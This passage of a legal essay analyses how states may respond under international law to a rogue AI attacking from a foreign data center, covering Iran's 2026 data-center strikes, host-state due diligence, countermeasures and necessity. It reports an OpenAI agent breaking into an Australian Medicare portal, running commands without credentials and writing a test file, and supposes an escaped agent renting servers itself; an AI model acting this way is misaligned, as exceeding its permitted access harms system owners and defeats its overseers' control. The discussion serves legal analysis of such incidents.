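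The victim state's missile strike might start an armed conflict. According to Just Security, Iran's bombardment of the Emirates and Bahrain undoubtedly began an armed conflict with each of them, even though the data centers it hit belonged to an American company. By the same reasoning, a missile that lands in the host state without its consent starts an armed conflict between the victim and the host. Some lawyers would disagree if the victim targeted only a non-state actor and did not attack the host's forces.

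If the law of armed conflict does apply, the victim may attack only a military objective. Under the accepted definition, in Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, the object must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. When a data center hosts a rogue AI, it is hard to say whose military action it contributes to, because the host is not fighting and the AI is not a party to the conflict. On an ordinary reading the data center is a civilian object, so a strike that made the law of armed conflict apply would also violate it.

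The victim could argue for a broader reading of "military objective", in which an AI that shuts down air defences is engaged in military action whether or not it is a party to the conflict. This argument has some merit, since the data center would be causing the same harm as an enemy command post. But the definition is meant to limit what armies may attack, and the broader reading would make a bank's server hall a target because of something that no armed force is doing. The broader reading is unnecessary if the host state adopts the AI's attacks as its own, because the AI is then in effect the host's weapon and the data center contributes to the host's military action.

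If the host state has agreed to a strike, or the strike for some other reason starts no armed conflict, it falls under human rights law, which is stricter about killing than the law of war. Police may intentionally use lethal force only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life, and they cannot accept bystander deaths as an army sometimes can. Because data center technicians threaten nobody, a peacetime strike would be very hard to justify unless the victim state had made sure that the building was empty.

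Governments dispute whether they owe these duties to people abroad. The United States denies that the main treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, binds it outside its territory. In 2001 the European Court of Human Rights rejected a case over NATO's bombing of a Belgrade television station, which killed 16 people, holding that the victims were not within the jurisdiction of the states that bombed it. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, said in 2018 that a state must respect the right to life of people abroad whom its military activities directly and foreseeably affect. Of these positions, only the Committee's would clearly protect the technicians from a foreign missile.

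### Iran's justification and the problem of shared servers

According to Hickey, Glick and colleagues (2026), in *In the Line of Fire*, Iran claimed that its enemy, the American military, had used the data centers to run systems for intelligence analysis and war simulations. Iranian state television also claimed that the Revolutionary Guard had attacked the data centers "to identify the role" they played in supporting the enemy. That purpose is no defence, because an attacker has to establish that its target is military before it fires.

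No public evidence confirms that the Gulf data centers were in military use. Just Security notes that the Pentagon uses Amazon's cloud under a large contract, but the contract is not enough, since the particular building has to serve the military. American rules generally require contractors to keep government data inside the United States or on military premises. But armed forces sometimes want processors close to the fighting to avoid delays in time-sensitive operations, so Just Security thinks they would more likely use Gulf data centers to run AI than to store data. If they did neither, and had no firm plans to, the strikes were unlawful. An attacker in doubt should presume that an object is civilian.

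Moffet and Travers judge Iran more harshly, calling the strikes likely war crimes. They think a strike might be indiscriminate even if the data centers had some military use, because a drone cannot pick out the military servers from the rest. Just Security declines to reach a verdict without knowing what was in the buildings. That caution seems right on the available facts, though Iran has offered little to support its claim.

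The disagreement partly reflects a wider one over dual-use objects, which serve both civilians and armed forces. The United States and Israel hold that a building that qualifies as a military objective is a target as a whole, so the attacker does not have to count damage to the civilian servers inside when judging whether civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must count that damage, and must use a more precise method, such as hacking, if one is feasible. Lawyers on both sides count deaths elsewhere that result from the loss of the servers, for example in a hospital that can no longer treat patients. Neither side counts mere inconvenience, such as a banking app that doesn't load.

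This dispute would matter a great deal if an AI occupied two racks in a commercial building. On the American and Israeli view, once those racks had made the building a military objective, the victim state could ignore the physical destruction of every other customer's machines. It would still have to estimate how losing those machines would affect people outside the building, and an attacker rarely knows who a data center's customers are. An accidental fire at a data center in Strasbourg, France, took 3.6 million web pages offline in 2021, according to Moffet and Travers. The Red Cross is developing a digital emblem to mark the systems of hospitals and aid organizations. Hickey and colleagues report that it reached the prototype stage in July 2026, but they doubt that it will solve the problem of shared infrastructure.

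Backups raise a different question in the law of armed conflict than in the law of self-defence. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), says that a data center can offer a definite military advantage whether or not its work can move elsewhere. Just Security largely agrees, but says that backups reduce the advantage and so how much civilian harm an attacker may cause. A commander in an ongoing war may therefore bomb one of ten enemy data centers, knowing that nine remain. A victim state that wants to use force in a country it is not at war with has to show that force is needed to stop the attack, and the other nine sites count heavily against it. A government lawyer who relied only on the analyses of the Iranian strikes could easily miss this, because they concern a war that had already started. Just Security expressly leaves aside whether Iran had any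 right to use force at all.

UNIDIR also warns that cloud services cross borders, so a state at war may be drawn into attacking data centers in neutral countries far from the fighting. A rogue AI could spread more widely than the cloud services any army uses. Iran is not the only state reported to have attacked data centers. On March 5, according to Hickey and colleagues, American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two in Tehran, and Iranian news agencies later published a list of dozens of sites in the region as "enemy technology infrastructure". This suggests that governments at war no longer regard commercial data centers as off limits, but it is not evidence that they would accept a strike on one in peacetime.

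### The Security Council's reaction

On March 11, 2026, the UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 2817 (2026)* on Iran's attacks by thirteen votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining. The Council condemned the attacks on the Gulf states and Jordan as a breach of international law and demanded that Iran stop them. It deplored Iran's deliberate targeting of airports, energy installations and "critical civilian infrastructure", and affirmed the right of self-defence in response to Iran's "armed attacks".

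The Council's resolution did not mention data centers. By September, Iran had fired thousands of drones and missiles, including more than 2,800 at the Emirates by the Wall Street Journal's count, and had hit homes and airports as well as Amazon's data centers. The Council would surely have condemned the campaign even if Iran had hit no data centers, so the resolution is weak evidence of what governments think about striking them.

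The resolution also left out the American and Israeli attack that came first. Iran's ambassador called it a "blatant misuse" of the Council, according to AFP's *UN Security Council demands Iran halt attacks on Gulf states* (2026). A Russian draft that asked all sides to stop fighting did not get the nine votes it needed. In Verfassungsblog's *Condemning the Counterstrike Without the Cause* (2026), Safia Southey argues that the Council could not properly judge Iran's claim of self-defence while ignoring the attack Iran said it was answering, because necessity and proportionality both depend on what the defender is responding to. Her objection has merit for Iran's dispute with the United States and Israel, but it is weaker for the data centers, since Iran would still have had to explain why it was necessary to bomb a company's buildings in the Emirates.

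A state attacked by a rogue AI would have to give the same kind of explanation, but it could not point to an enemy army's use of the building. It might get a more sympathetic hearing than Iran did, especially if the AI had killed many people and the host state had ignored every warning. If it did not get one, the host state could call the missile strike an armed attack, as the Council called Iran's, and claim the right to defend itself against the state that launched it.

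## The host state's duty to stop harm from its territory

A host state that protests a foreign missile strike may itself face a complaint that it broke its duty of due diligence by letting an AI attack another country from its territory. This complaint does not require the AI's acts to amount to an armed attack or to be attributable to the host state.

### The cases behind the duty

Due diligence grew out of nineteenth-century disputes about neutrality and the treatment of foreigners. One dispute concerned the *Alabama*, a warship that a private English shipyard built for the Confederacy during the American Civil War. American diplomats warned Britain, which was neutral, what the ship was for, but British officials acted too late to stop it from sailing in 1862. In 1872, arbitrators in Geneva ordered Britain to pay the United States $15.5 million for this and similar failures. Britain had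 argued that its laws gave the government too little power to intervene, but the arbitrators rejected that defense. They were applying rules that the two countries had agreed to by treaty, but it is now a general principle that a state can't use gaps in its own law to excuse a breach of international law.

The *Trail Smelter* arbitration extended the idea to ordinary industry. A privately owned smelter in British Columbia released sulphur dioxide that drifted into Washington State and damaged crops and trees. In 1941 the arbitrators held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the consequences are serious and the evidence of injury is clear and convincing. They also limited the smelter's emissions. Nobody at the smelter meant to hurt American farmers, so a victim state can cite the case even when no human directed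 the attack. The case is less useful for deciding how much care a state owes, because Canada had already agreed to pay for proven damage.

In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the International Court of Justice said that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory "for acts contrary to the rights of other States". Two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946, and more than forty sailors died. The Court never established who laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and failed to warn the ships.

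The Court also held that a state's control over its territory doesn't by itself prove that it knew what was happening there. But because that control often keeps a victim from collecting direct evidence, the victim may rely on circumstantial evidence that leaves no room for reasonable doubt. Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, and the Court concluded that nobody could have mined it without Albania's knowledge.

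Three weeks after the explosions in the Corfu Channel case, the British navy swept the minefield without Albania's consent, partly to secure evidence. The International Court of Justice held that this violated Albanian sovereignty, although Albania's failure to carry out its own duties was an extenuating circumstance. A victim state that sent commandos to seize servers from a data center would face the same objection.

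In *Armed Activities* (2005), Uganda claimed self-defence against rebels in Congo and brought a counterclaim accusing Congo, then called Zaire, of tolerating them. The Court found that neither government had been in a position to stop the groups in the border area, and did not treat Zaire's inaction as toleration. Judge Peter Tomka disagreed, arguing that difficult terrain and the absence of a central government do not make the duty of vigilance less strict. But the Court did hold Uganda responsible for failing to restrain rebel groups in Ituri, a Congolese district that the Ugandan army occupied, even when those groups acted on their own account.

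The duty in Ituri came from the law of occupation, but the contrast with the mountains suggests that a state bears more responsibility where it is actually in control. A commercial data center in a capital city is much more like Ituri than like the mountains in this respect.

The International Court of Justice dealt most fully with capacity and knowledge in its 2007 judgment in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. It held that Serbia had not committed the genocide at Srebrenica but had failed to prevent it. How much a state must do depends on its capacity to influence the people likely to commit the crime, which depends on its distance from the events and the strength of its links with those people. The duty begins when the state learns of a serious risk, or should normally have learned of it. A state can't defend itself by proving that its own efforts would have failed, because several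 states acting together might have succeeded. The Court was interpreting the Genocide Convention and expressly declined to set a rule for every duty of prevention, so the judgment applies to an AI only by analogy.

The Court's advisory opinion on climate change, delivered on July 23, 2025, shows that the duty can require a state to pass laws before anyone complains. The Court held that customary law obliges states to prevent significant harm to the environment, including the climate, and that the standard of care is stringent because the threat is so grave. What each state must do depends on its means. A state can break the duty by failing to regulate private companies' emissions, even if other states also contributed to the harm. The opinion is the strongest recent support for expecting governments to regulate dangerous technology in advance, but it is not binding, and it concerns environmental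 harm, which does not include an AI locking hospital computers.

### What the victim state has to show

Four elements recur in these cases.

- **Knowledge, or reason to know.** Officials knew about the harmful activity, or had information that would have alerted a reasonable government. What a data center's staff know is not automatically what the state knows.
- **A risk of serious harm.** The arbitrators in *Trail Smelter* required serious consequences, and environmental law usually requires "significant" harm. A nuisance is not enough.
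- **Capacity.** The state could have done something useful. This includes legal power over the operator, physical access to the building and the ability to ask others for help.
- **Reasonable measures.** The state did less than a reasonable government with the same knowledge and means would have done.

The second element covers the risk of harm as well as harm itself. In 2001 the International Law Commission adopted draft articles on preventing cross-border harm from hazardous activities, which define risk to include both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. The low-probability category fits an AI that will probably stay under control but could kill thousands if it did not. The draft articles require states to authorise such activities in advance, assess the risk and notify the countries that might suffer. But they apply only to harm through physical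 consequences, so they don't cover stolen files, and it is unclear whether they cover a ventilator that stops because of malicious code.

Due diligence is a duty of effort. Suppose a host state receives a detailed warning at noon. Its technicians disconnect the wrong servers at two o'clock, discover the mistake at four and cut off the whole building at six. Twelve patients die abroad in the meantime. The deaths don't prove a breach, which depends on whether a reasonable government would have cut off the building at noon, knowing that this would take a bank offline. A court could easily say no if the early evidence suggested a minor intrusion, but the answer is probably yes if the noon warning reported that patients were dying.

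Proving a breach may not bring compensation. Bosnia received no money for Serbia's failure to prevent the killings at Srebrenica, because the Court could not say with enough certainty that Serbian efforts would have averted them. In 2022, however, the Court made Uganda prove that its failures as the occupying power in Ituri had not caused particular injuries there, and ordered it to pay Congo $325 million for the war as a whole. If a host refuses to turn off a data center, causation looks simple, since a shutdown would have ended the attacks from that building. The host will reply that the AI would have kept attacking from copies elsewhere. Those copies would reduce the compensation, just as they weaken the case for a missile strike.

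### Whether the duty applies in cyberspace

Governments disagree about whether this duty binds them when the harm travels through computer networks. In 2015 a UN group of government experts, with American, Russian and Chinese members, agreed on voluntary norms, including one that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for "internationally wrongful acts" using information technology. A later group explained in 2021 that a state that knows of such activity should take reasonable steps within its capacity to end it, and may ask other governments or companies for help. The group did not expect states to monitor everything on their networks.

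The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) goes further and treats the duty as binding law. Under Rule 6, a state must exercise due diligence in not allowing its territory, or cyber infrastructure under its governmental control, to be used for operations that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them. Rule 7 requires it to take all feasible measures to end such operations. The manual interprets these rules as requiring the host to act once an operation is under way or someone has taken material steps towards a specific one, but not as a general duty to prevent attacks.

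Many governments have since accepted a binding duty in their own published positions. They include the Netherlands and France (2019), Finland (2020), Germany, Japan, Norway and Switzerland (2021), Sweden (2022), Ireland and Costa Rica (2023) and Austria (2024). The African Union's common position also recognises the duty, and the European Union's members issued a similar joint declaration in November 2024.

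Fewer states doubt that due diligence is a binding duty, but their views matter a great deal here. The United States wrote in 2021 that it had not found the state practice and sense of legal obligation needed to make due diligence a general duty under international law. The United Kingdom took a similar view of a duty specific to cyberspace, arguing that states would hardly have called the norm voluntary if it were already law. Israel and New Zealand expressed doubts in 2020. A UN working group open to all member states finished in July 2025 without making the norm binding, and the division among states seems to have lasted into 2026.

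The American position is hard to reconcile with American history. The United States was the claimant in the *Alabama* and *Trail Smelter* arbitrations. In 1887 its Supreme Court upheld a federal law against counterfeiting foreign banknotes on the ground that the law of nations requires every government to use due diligence to prevent wrongs against other nations from being committed in its territory. American lawyers can answer that neutrality, pollution and counterfeiting each have their own rules, and that nobody has shown that a general duty underlies them.

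The better view is that the duty applies to data centers. The Court in *Corfu Channel* stated it in terms of territory, without limiting it to particular technologies, and a data center is as much on a state's territory as a smelter is. It would be strange if a government had to act against a company whose fumes poisoned patients across the border but not against one whose servers switched off their ventilators. The duty's requirements online are much less settled. A court is unlikely to find that a host state had to search its data centers for AIs that nobody had reported.

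### The problem of the "wrongful act"

A host state could accept the UN norm and still say that it doesn't cover a rogue AI. The norm concerns "internationally wrongful acts", which only states and international organisations can commit, and no state is responsible for what a rogue AI did. Under Australia's published position on cyberspace, which uses the same phrase, a state that knows of such an act coming from its territory should take reasonable steps to end it if it can.

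This objection would also exclude criminal gangs, which cannot commit an internationally wrongful act unless their conduct is attributable to a state. If the phrase carried its technical meaning, the norm would be almost useless against ransomware gangs, which are among the main reasons governments want it. The older cases don't contain the phrase. The Court held Albania responsible for mines whose owner it never identified, and the fumes in *Trail Smelter* were a by-product of lawful business.

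Under the Tallinn Manual, a host state's duty to stop private hackers depends on whether their operation would have breached an obligation to the victim state if the host had carried it out itself. The same test works for an AI because it doesn't depend on what kind of thing the attacker is. A state that shut down another country's hospitals would plainly violate international law, so a host must act against an AI that does the same.

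The same test excludes some harm that governments care about. Most states do not regard spying as unlawful in itself. If an AI only reads a foreign ministry's files, the host could argue that it has no duty to stop the AI, because it would have broken no rule by reading the files itself. The victim state would need to point to something more, such as altered records or a disabled service.

### From developing an AI to hosting one

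Writers who argue that states have a duty over AI have mostly had developers in mind. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that states must regulate AI development because it might cause human extinction. They say that experts disagree about how likely extinction is but generally accept that the risk is above zero. They consider the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay preventing irreversible harm, a general principle of international law. They then argue that the right to life in human rights law turns this principle into a positive obligation to regulate. They find that existing instruments, including the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI, don't address the danger.

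The second step is the most doubtful. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the precautionary principle's legal contours are still debated, and several governments have long denied that it is a rule of customary law. The climate opinion gives precaution a more modest role, in which it helps determine how much care a state owes when it already has a duty. This supports a claim that governments must take poorly understood AI risks seriously, but it is weaker support for a free-standing obligation to regulate an entire industry.

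If the argument works for development, it seems to apply to hosting too, because the danger comes when somebody runs the model, perhaps in a different country from the one where its developer trained it. But extending the argument to every host would oblige every state with a data center to investigate what data center customers are running, which is the general monitoring that the UN experts said they did not expect. Druzin and colleagues are also concerned with extinction. An AI that disables several hospitals, though grave, doesn't give a host state the same reason to act on a remote possibility.

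A workable version would apply to the few very large sites that can run the most advanced systems at scale. The host could require their operators to know who their customers are and to be able to cut one off quickly. Druzin and colleagues note that the AI Act requires some systems to have a safe way to be switched off, but doubt how well this would work in practice. An off switch at the data center doesn't depend on the AI's design, although it stops only the copies running there.

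The Partnership on AI's analysis for Just Security comes closer to covering hosting. It proposes a duty that extends to deploying AI agents as well as developing them, protects companies and individuals abroad as well as states, and applies whether the harm comes from a malfunction or from misuse. An agent that a customer runs on rented servers has presumably been deployed where the servers are. But if the agent has escaped and rented the servers itself, nobody deployed it there, so a literal reading would leave out the most dangerous case. The proposal's purpose supports including that case, since a malfunction is no less harmful after the agent has moved.

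The Partnership's recommended measures mostly suit a developer or its regulator. Testing before release and restricting what an agent can do are of little use to a host state that first hears of the AI from a foreign ambassador. Continued testing and failure detection after release are more relevant, because an operator could watch for abnormal traffic.

Hosting therefore falls under the general territorial duty more clearly than under the AI-specific proposals, because the rulings in *Trail Smelter* and *Corfu Channel* depended on where the harm came from, not on who made its source. The developer's state and the host state may both have duties, but different ones. The developer's state can regulate testing and release years before any incident, as governments that license polluters are expected to do under the climate opinion. An ordinary host state mainly has to respond when somebody tells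 it about the AI.

### The Medicare portal

The 2026 breach of an Australian government website is the closest thing to a real test of this duty. An OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. The main dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on nearly 100 pages of emails and messages that the government released to parliament. The dates are in Australian time, so the breach fell on June 18 in the United States.

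- **June 19.** The agent failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Between about four and five in the morning, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data.
- **August 12.** By this date, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach, which it found by reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs.
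- **September 10.** At 2:42 a.m., OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public.
- **September 11.** Staff saw the email at 2:12 p.m. during a daily check of the inbox.
- **September 15.** The agency confirmed the vulnerability. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, it notified the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, on the same day.
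- **September 19.** Nine days after the email, the news had reached the prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator.
- **September 24.** The government announced the breach.

The harm was small. OpenAI told the agency that its model had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. The model read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. He also said that the agent's dealings with three other government sites appeared entirely normal. The premier of New South Wales later said that an OpenAI agent had accessed a research database at the state's crime statistics office, according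 to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026).

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese directed his anger at OpenAI, expressing "extreme concern" to its chief executive, Sam Altman, and complaining about the delay (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). OpenAI apologised and offered to set up an Australian task force (The Queenslander, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026). In October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in Sydney that the breach should not have happened and that the company's response had not been good enough.

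### What the United States knew and owed

The United States was the developer's state and may also have been the host state. OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly where the agent was running, and a victim that wanted to hold the United States to a host's duty would first have to show that the agent was running there.

The next difficulty is whether the United States knew about the breach. Nothing made public suggests that any American official knew before Australia did. OpenAI missed the breach for nearly two months, and the company's learning of it in August does not mean that the government knew. Australia could argue that Washington had reason to know that such breaches might happen. That argument is weak for June, because the Hugging Face intrusion came a month later. It is stronger for anything after July, because by then an American company had publicly admitted losing track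 of its agents.

Washington could have helped mainly by acting in advance, because the attack was over by the time OpenAI emailed Australia. Kwon testified that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests and raises an alarm if they interact with the internet unexpectedly. He said this had allowed the company to tell New South Wales about another unauthorised access within 48 hours. If a company can add such monitoring within weeks of an incident, a regulator could have required it earlier. Washington could also have required companies to report breaches to foreign victims promptly, which would have spared Australia the month's wait between OpenAI's discovery and its email.

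On the public facts, the United States probably broke no duty to Australia. It didn't know about the breach, the access was over, and the harm was far from serious. An American intelligence officer who read the same files would have been spying, which most governments don't treat as unlawful in itself, though the test file on the server gives Australia a slightly better argument. Even under Australia's position, a state has to act only when it knows of a wrongful act and can end it. The United States would add that it recognises no general duty. Australia's better complaint is about the lack of regulation beforehand, but that rests on an analogy with the climate opinion that no court has drawn.

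Australia is not known to have made any legal claim against the United States. TechRadar reported that Prime Minister Albanese warned of "legal consequences", but his dispute was with OpenAI. His government ordered a review of Australia's own arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident, as the title of the prime minister's department's *Terms of Reference* indicates.

Australia had treated Russia differently four years earlier. After Russian criminals allegedly stole customers' medical records from the insurer Medibank in 2022, Australian officials said Moscow must be held to account for them, according to AP's *Australia blames Russians for health insurance data theft*. There were good reasons for the difference. The Medibank theft exposed the data of about 9.7 million people, and the thieves published records on the dark web. The United States is also Australia's closest ally, and the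 two governments were already at odds over Australia's rules for American technology companies. Calling for a country to be held to account is a political demand, which needn't rest on a legal theory. Australia's silence in 2026 is therefore poor evidence that it thinks a host state owes nothing for an AI's acts.

Australia responded with domestic law instead. In November the government accepted the review's recommendations, which include mandatory reporting of AI incidents, evaluation of models and possible criminal law reform, Infobae reported. No criminal case against OpenAI had begun by then. The federal police told parliament that nobody had formally reported a crime, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a news report reposted on HeadTopics.

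### The four hosts

A host that shelters the AI breaches its duty because it knows about the attacks and can stop them but chooses not to. The Court reasoned similarly about the first hours of the Tehran embassy seizure, when Iran's authorities knew they had to act, had the means and did nothing. The breach begins once the host has the information and a reasonable chance to act on it, so the victim can't claim for harm before the warning unless the host already knew. The host may have a defence if the AI has only been reading files, but not if hospitals are losing power. The victim may respond to a breach with measures that don't involve force.

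A host that cooperates has normally done what the law requires, even if some attacks continue while it works. It should also pass on what it learns. If the operator's logs show that the AI has copied itself to a data center in another country, *Corfu Channel* supports a duty to warn that country. A host whose courts take days to approve a shutdown would probably be in breach even if its officials worked as hard as they legally could, because a state can't use a gap in its own law as an excuse. Britain tried that excuse over the *Alabama* and failed.

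A host state that lacks the means to stop the AI does not breach its duty if it does what it can, including asking for help. It can't excuse inaction by claiming that the AI would have escaped anyway, because the International Court of Justice rejected that kind of excuse in the Bosnian genocide case. It may refuse a particular offer of help for a good reason, such as keeping a rival's military engineers away from its ministries' data, but it is probably in breach if it refuses all help and leaves the servers running.

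A host state that doesn't know about the AI has not broken its duty unless it should have known. Neither the UN experts nor the Tallinn experts expected a state to search its networks. The conclusion could change if, for example, an operator reported strange traffic to a regulator who filed the report unread, or a foreign government sent a warning to the wrong office. The Medicare documents show how easily a warning can be missed: a well-equipped agency took about 36 hours to notice an email about a break-in to its own server. To start the host's time to respond, a victim state should send its warning to people who will read it at once, and keep proof that they did.

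Reporting laws will also change what host states know. Van Benthem notes on EJIL: Talk! that Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024, and that such designations require operators to reduce risks and notify the authorities. Australia's planned rules would bring its government more reports about AI systems out of control. A government that receives these reports can no longer plead ignorance, which gives cautious governments a bad reason not to ask for them. The climate opinion partly addresses this problem, because a state that must regulate a known danger can't rely on having chosen not to look. But until a court extends that reasoning from greenhouse gases to rented servers, a host state that doesn't ask for reports has an easier defence.

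## Lawful responses other than self-defence

A host state's breach of due diligence does not by itself let the victim state use force. If the host ignores a demand to end the breach and repair the damage, the victim may take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make the host meet its obligations. Article 50 of the 2001 Articles on State Responsibility bars countermeasures that involve force. The UN General Assembly's 1970 Declaration on Friendly Relations likewise told states not to carry out reprisals by force.

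A state cannot invoke self-defence just because another country's ministry ignored its warning, since self-defence is a response to an armed attack and ignoring a warning is not one. The rule also has a practical basis, because almost every country with a large hosting industry has at some time been slow to act against criminals on its servers. If such delay justified force, most of these countries could lawfully be attacked, and only states able to strike abroad could exercise the right.

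### Whether a persistent refusal should be enough

The argument against this rule is most persuasive when a host has had proof for months, could end the attacks with one order and has refused every request. Vidmar, who rejects the unwilling-or-unable doctrine, describes how a lawyer might make this argument in *The Use of Force as a Plea of Necessity*. He reads the doctrine as attributing the attack to the host because the host failed to prevent it. He thinks this may have been plausible for Afghanistan in 2001, given how close the Taliban government was to al-Qaeda. It is much less plausible for a host that is doing all it can, since that host would be held responsible for the attack without being at fault.

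Defenders of the rule have to accept that it can leave an attacked state with few remedies. Arimatsu (2013), in *The Law of State Responsibility in Relation to Border Crossings*, notes that the International Court of Justice's 2005 judgment on Congo left Uganda with no satisfactory remedy except countermeasures, although rebels had been attacking it from Congolese soil. In the 2003 *Oil Platforms* case, Judge Bruno Simma had suggested allowing limited, proportionate force against hostile acts too small to count as armed attacks. According to Stroppa's *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations*, a minority of the *Tallinn Manual* experts took a similar view. But Simma was discussing one state's response to another state's military action, and a host that merely refuses to act has not taken any.

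These are reasonable arguments for changing the law, but they do not describe current law. Existing law also covers the worst case, in which the host's refusal becomes a policy of keeping the attacks going. The host has then adopted the attacks, as Iran adopted the occupation of the American embassy, and they count as its own acts. The remaining case is a host that refuses out of inertia or to keep the data center's business, and countermeasures against it can be quite severe.

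### Countermeasures, step by step

The Articles set out a procedure, and a victim state that skips a step risks committing a wrong of its own.

1. **Establish the breach.** The host must actually have broken an obligation it owed the victim. An honest belief that it did is not enough, so a victim that misjudges the facts is responsible for its own measures.
2. **Call on the host to comply.** The victim should say what it wants, for example that the host disconnect a named building from the internet. It need not do so in writing, though a written demand is easier to prove.
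3. **Give notice and offer to negotiate.** The victim tells the host that it has decided to take countermeasures. It may skip this step if it needs urgent measures to preserve its rights, as it probably would while patients were dying.
4. **Keep the measure proportionate.** It must be commensurate with the injury, taking into account how grave the breach is and which rights are at stake. It need not match the breach in kind.
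5. **Keep it reversible as far as possible.** The victim should choose measures that let it resume its obligations afterwards.
6. **Stop when the host complies.** The victim must also suspend its measures if the breach has ended and the dispute is before a court that can bind both states.

Stroppa points out that even in an emergency the victim should first demand that the host act, though she notes that some scholars doubt whether customary law requires this. The demand takes little time, since the victim can attach its evidence and the host can answer within minutes.

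A state that has been wronged can still respond unlawfully, as happened in a dispute over dams on the Danube. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed by treaty to build the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros project together, but Hungary abandoned its share of the work. Czechoslovakia responded by diverting most of the river into a canal on its own territory. In 1997 the International Court of Justice held that Hungary had broken the treaty but that the diversion was a disproportionate response. A response does not have to match the wrong exactly, however. France had refused to let an American airline change to a smaller aircraft in London on its way to Paris, and the United States threatened to stop Air France's flights to Los Angeles. In 1978 an arbitral tribunal found that the American response was not clearly disproportionate.

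If a host state shelters the AI, the victim state could suspend the landing rights of the host's airline, stop performing a treaty on police cooperation, or freeze some of the host government's assets. Trade treaties are less useful, because members of the World Trade Organization need its authorization before they suspend trade concessions over a breach of its rules. Any of these measures might persuade the host government that the data center's rent isn't worth the trouble, but none would stop the AI immediately.

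### Hacking the AI as a countermeasure

Stopping the AI directly would require cyber action. Stroppa's example of a countermeasure is a "hack-back", in which a state breaks into the system that attacked it. Governments that treat sovereignty as a binding rule would normally consider this a violation of the host's sovereignty. The host's breach can excuse the violation if the operation stays below the level of force. Disconnecting the servers from the network is much less likely to count as force than making them overheat.

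The host would object that countermeasures may serve only to induce a state to comply, and that a hack does the host's job without inducing it to do anything. This is a fair reading of Article 49. The victim can answer that the International Law Commission also describes the purpose of countermeasures as securing an end to the breach, which the hack achieves. The victim's position is stronger if it cuts the connection, leaves the disks alone and offers to hand over control as soon as the host takes charge of the shutdown, because the hack then puts pressure on the host and, unlike deleting the model's weights, is easy to reverse.

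Countermeasures against a data center can also harm its other users. Article 50 protects fundamental human rights, so the victim may not knowingly cut off a local hospital's patient records to put pressure on the hospital's government. A neighbouring country whose government email runs on the same machines may also be able to complain, because the host's breach excuses what the victim does to the host but not a violation of a third state's rights. A shop that loses a day's online sales has a weaker complaint, because countermeasures often hurt businesses that have no legal right at stake.

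The victim might want to automate the operation, since an AI attacks faster than officials can meet to discuss it. Stroppa thinks this is very hard to do lawfully because autonomous systems cannot reliably judge whether a state has broken a rule, whether an operation is attributable to it or whether a response is proportionate. Software has improved a great deal, so some of her technical doubts may be out of date. Her legal point doesn't depend on the technology, because the state that deploys the system bears the risk of its mistakes. Officials could reduce that risk by approving the target and method beforehand and leaving only the timing to the machine.

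### Hosts that have broken no duty

States may take countermeasures only against a host that is breaching international law, so at first they could not take them against the three hosts that are not sheltering the AI. Hacking a data center in any of those countries would violate the host's rights, and no breach by the host would excuse it.

A government that does not recognise a general duty of due diligence may struggle to justify countermeasures even against a state that shelters the AI. If an AI in a foreign data center attacked American hospitals, the United States, which does not recognise that duty as general law, would need to show that the host had breached some other obligation, perhaps one in a treaty between them.

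A small victim state may also have little or no cyber force and want an ally to act for it. Estonia argued in 2019 that states that were not directly injured may take countermeasures in support of one that was. France rejected the idea the same year. The International Law Commission had called the practice embryonic in 2001 and left the question open.

Retorsion is an unfriendly act that breaks no rule of international law, so a state needs no legal justification for it. A state can expel diplomats, end voluntary aid or restrict trade that no treaty protects. It can also order its own network operators to drop all traffic from the data center, which would help far more during an attack. The AI may find another route in, but blocking takes minutes, harms the host very little and requires no proof of fault.

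### The plea of necessity

A victim state may be able to plead necessity even if the host state is blameless, because the plea does not depend on the host's conduct. Article 25 excuses a state for breaking an obligation when this is its only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. *Plea of necessity*, published by CCDCOE, the NATO-affiliated centre behind the *Tallinn Manual*, says the plea can cover action against non-state actors even when that action infringes the rights of a state that is not responsible.

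The plea of necessity also avoids the argument over whether software can be an attacker. Unlike Article 51, it covers dangers that have no attacker, such as a bursting dam, a fire or an oil slick. In March 1967 the Liberian tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and began spilling oil. When other measures failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. It offered no legal justification beyond the extreme danger, and no state protested. Britain destroyed foreign property because of a hazard nobody had intended, which is closer to the case of a rogue AI than a raid on a guerrilla camp is. The comparison is weakened by the fact that a data center, unlike a wreck on the high seas, is on another state's land and has people inside.

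Article 25 sets strict conditions, and the victim must meet all of them.

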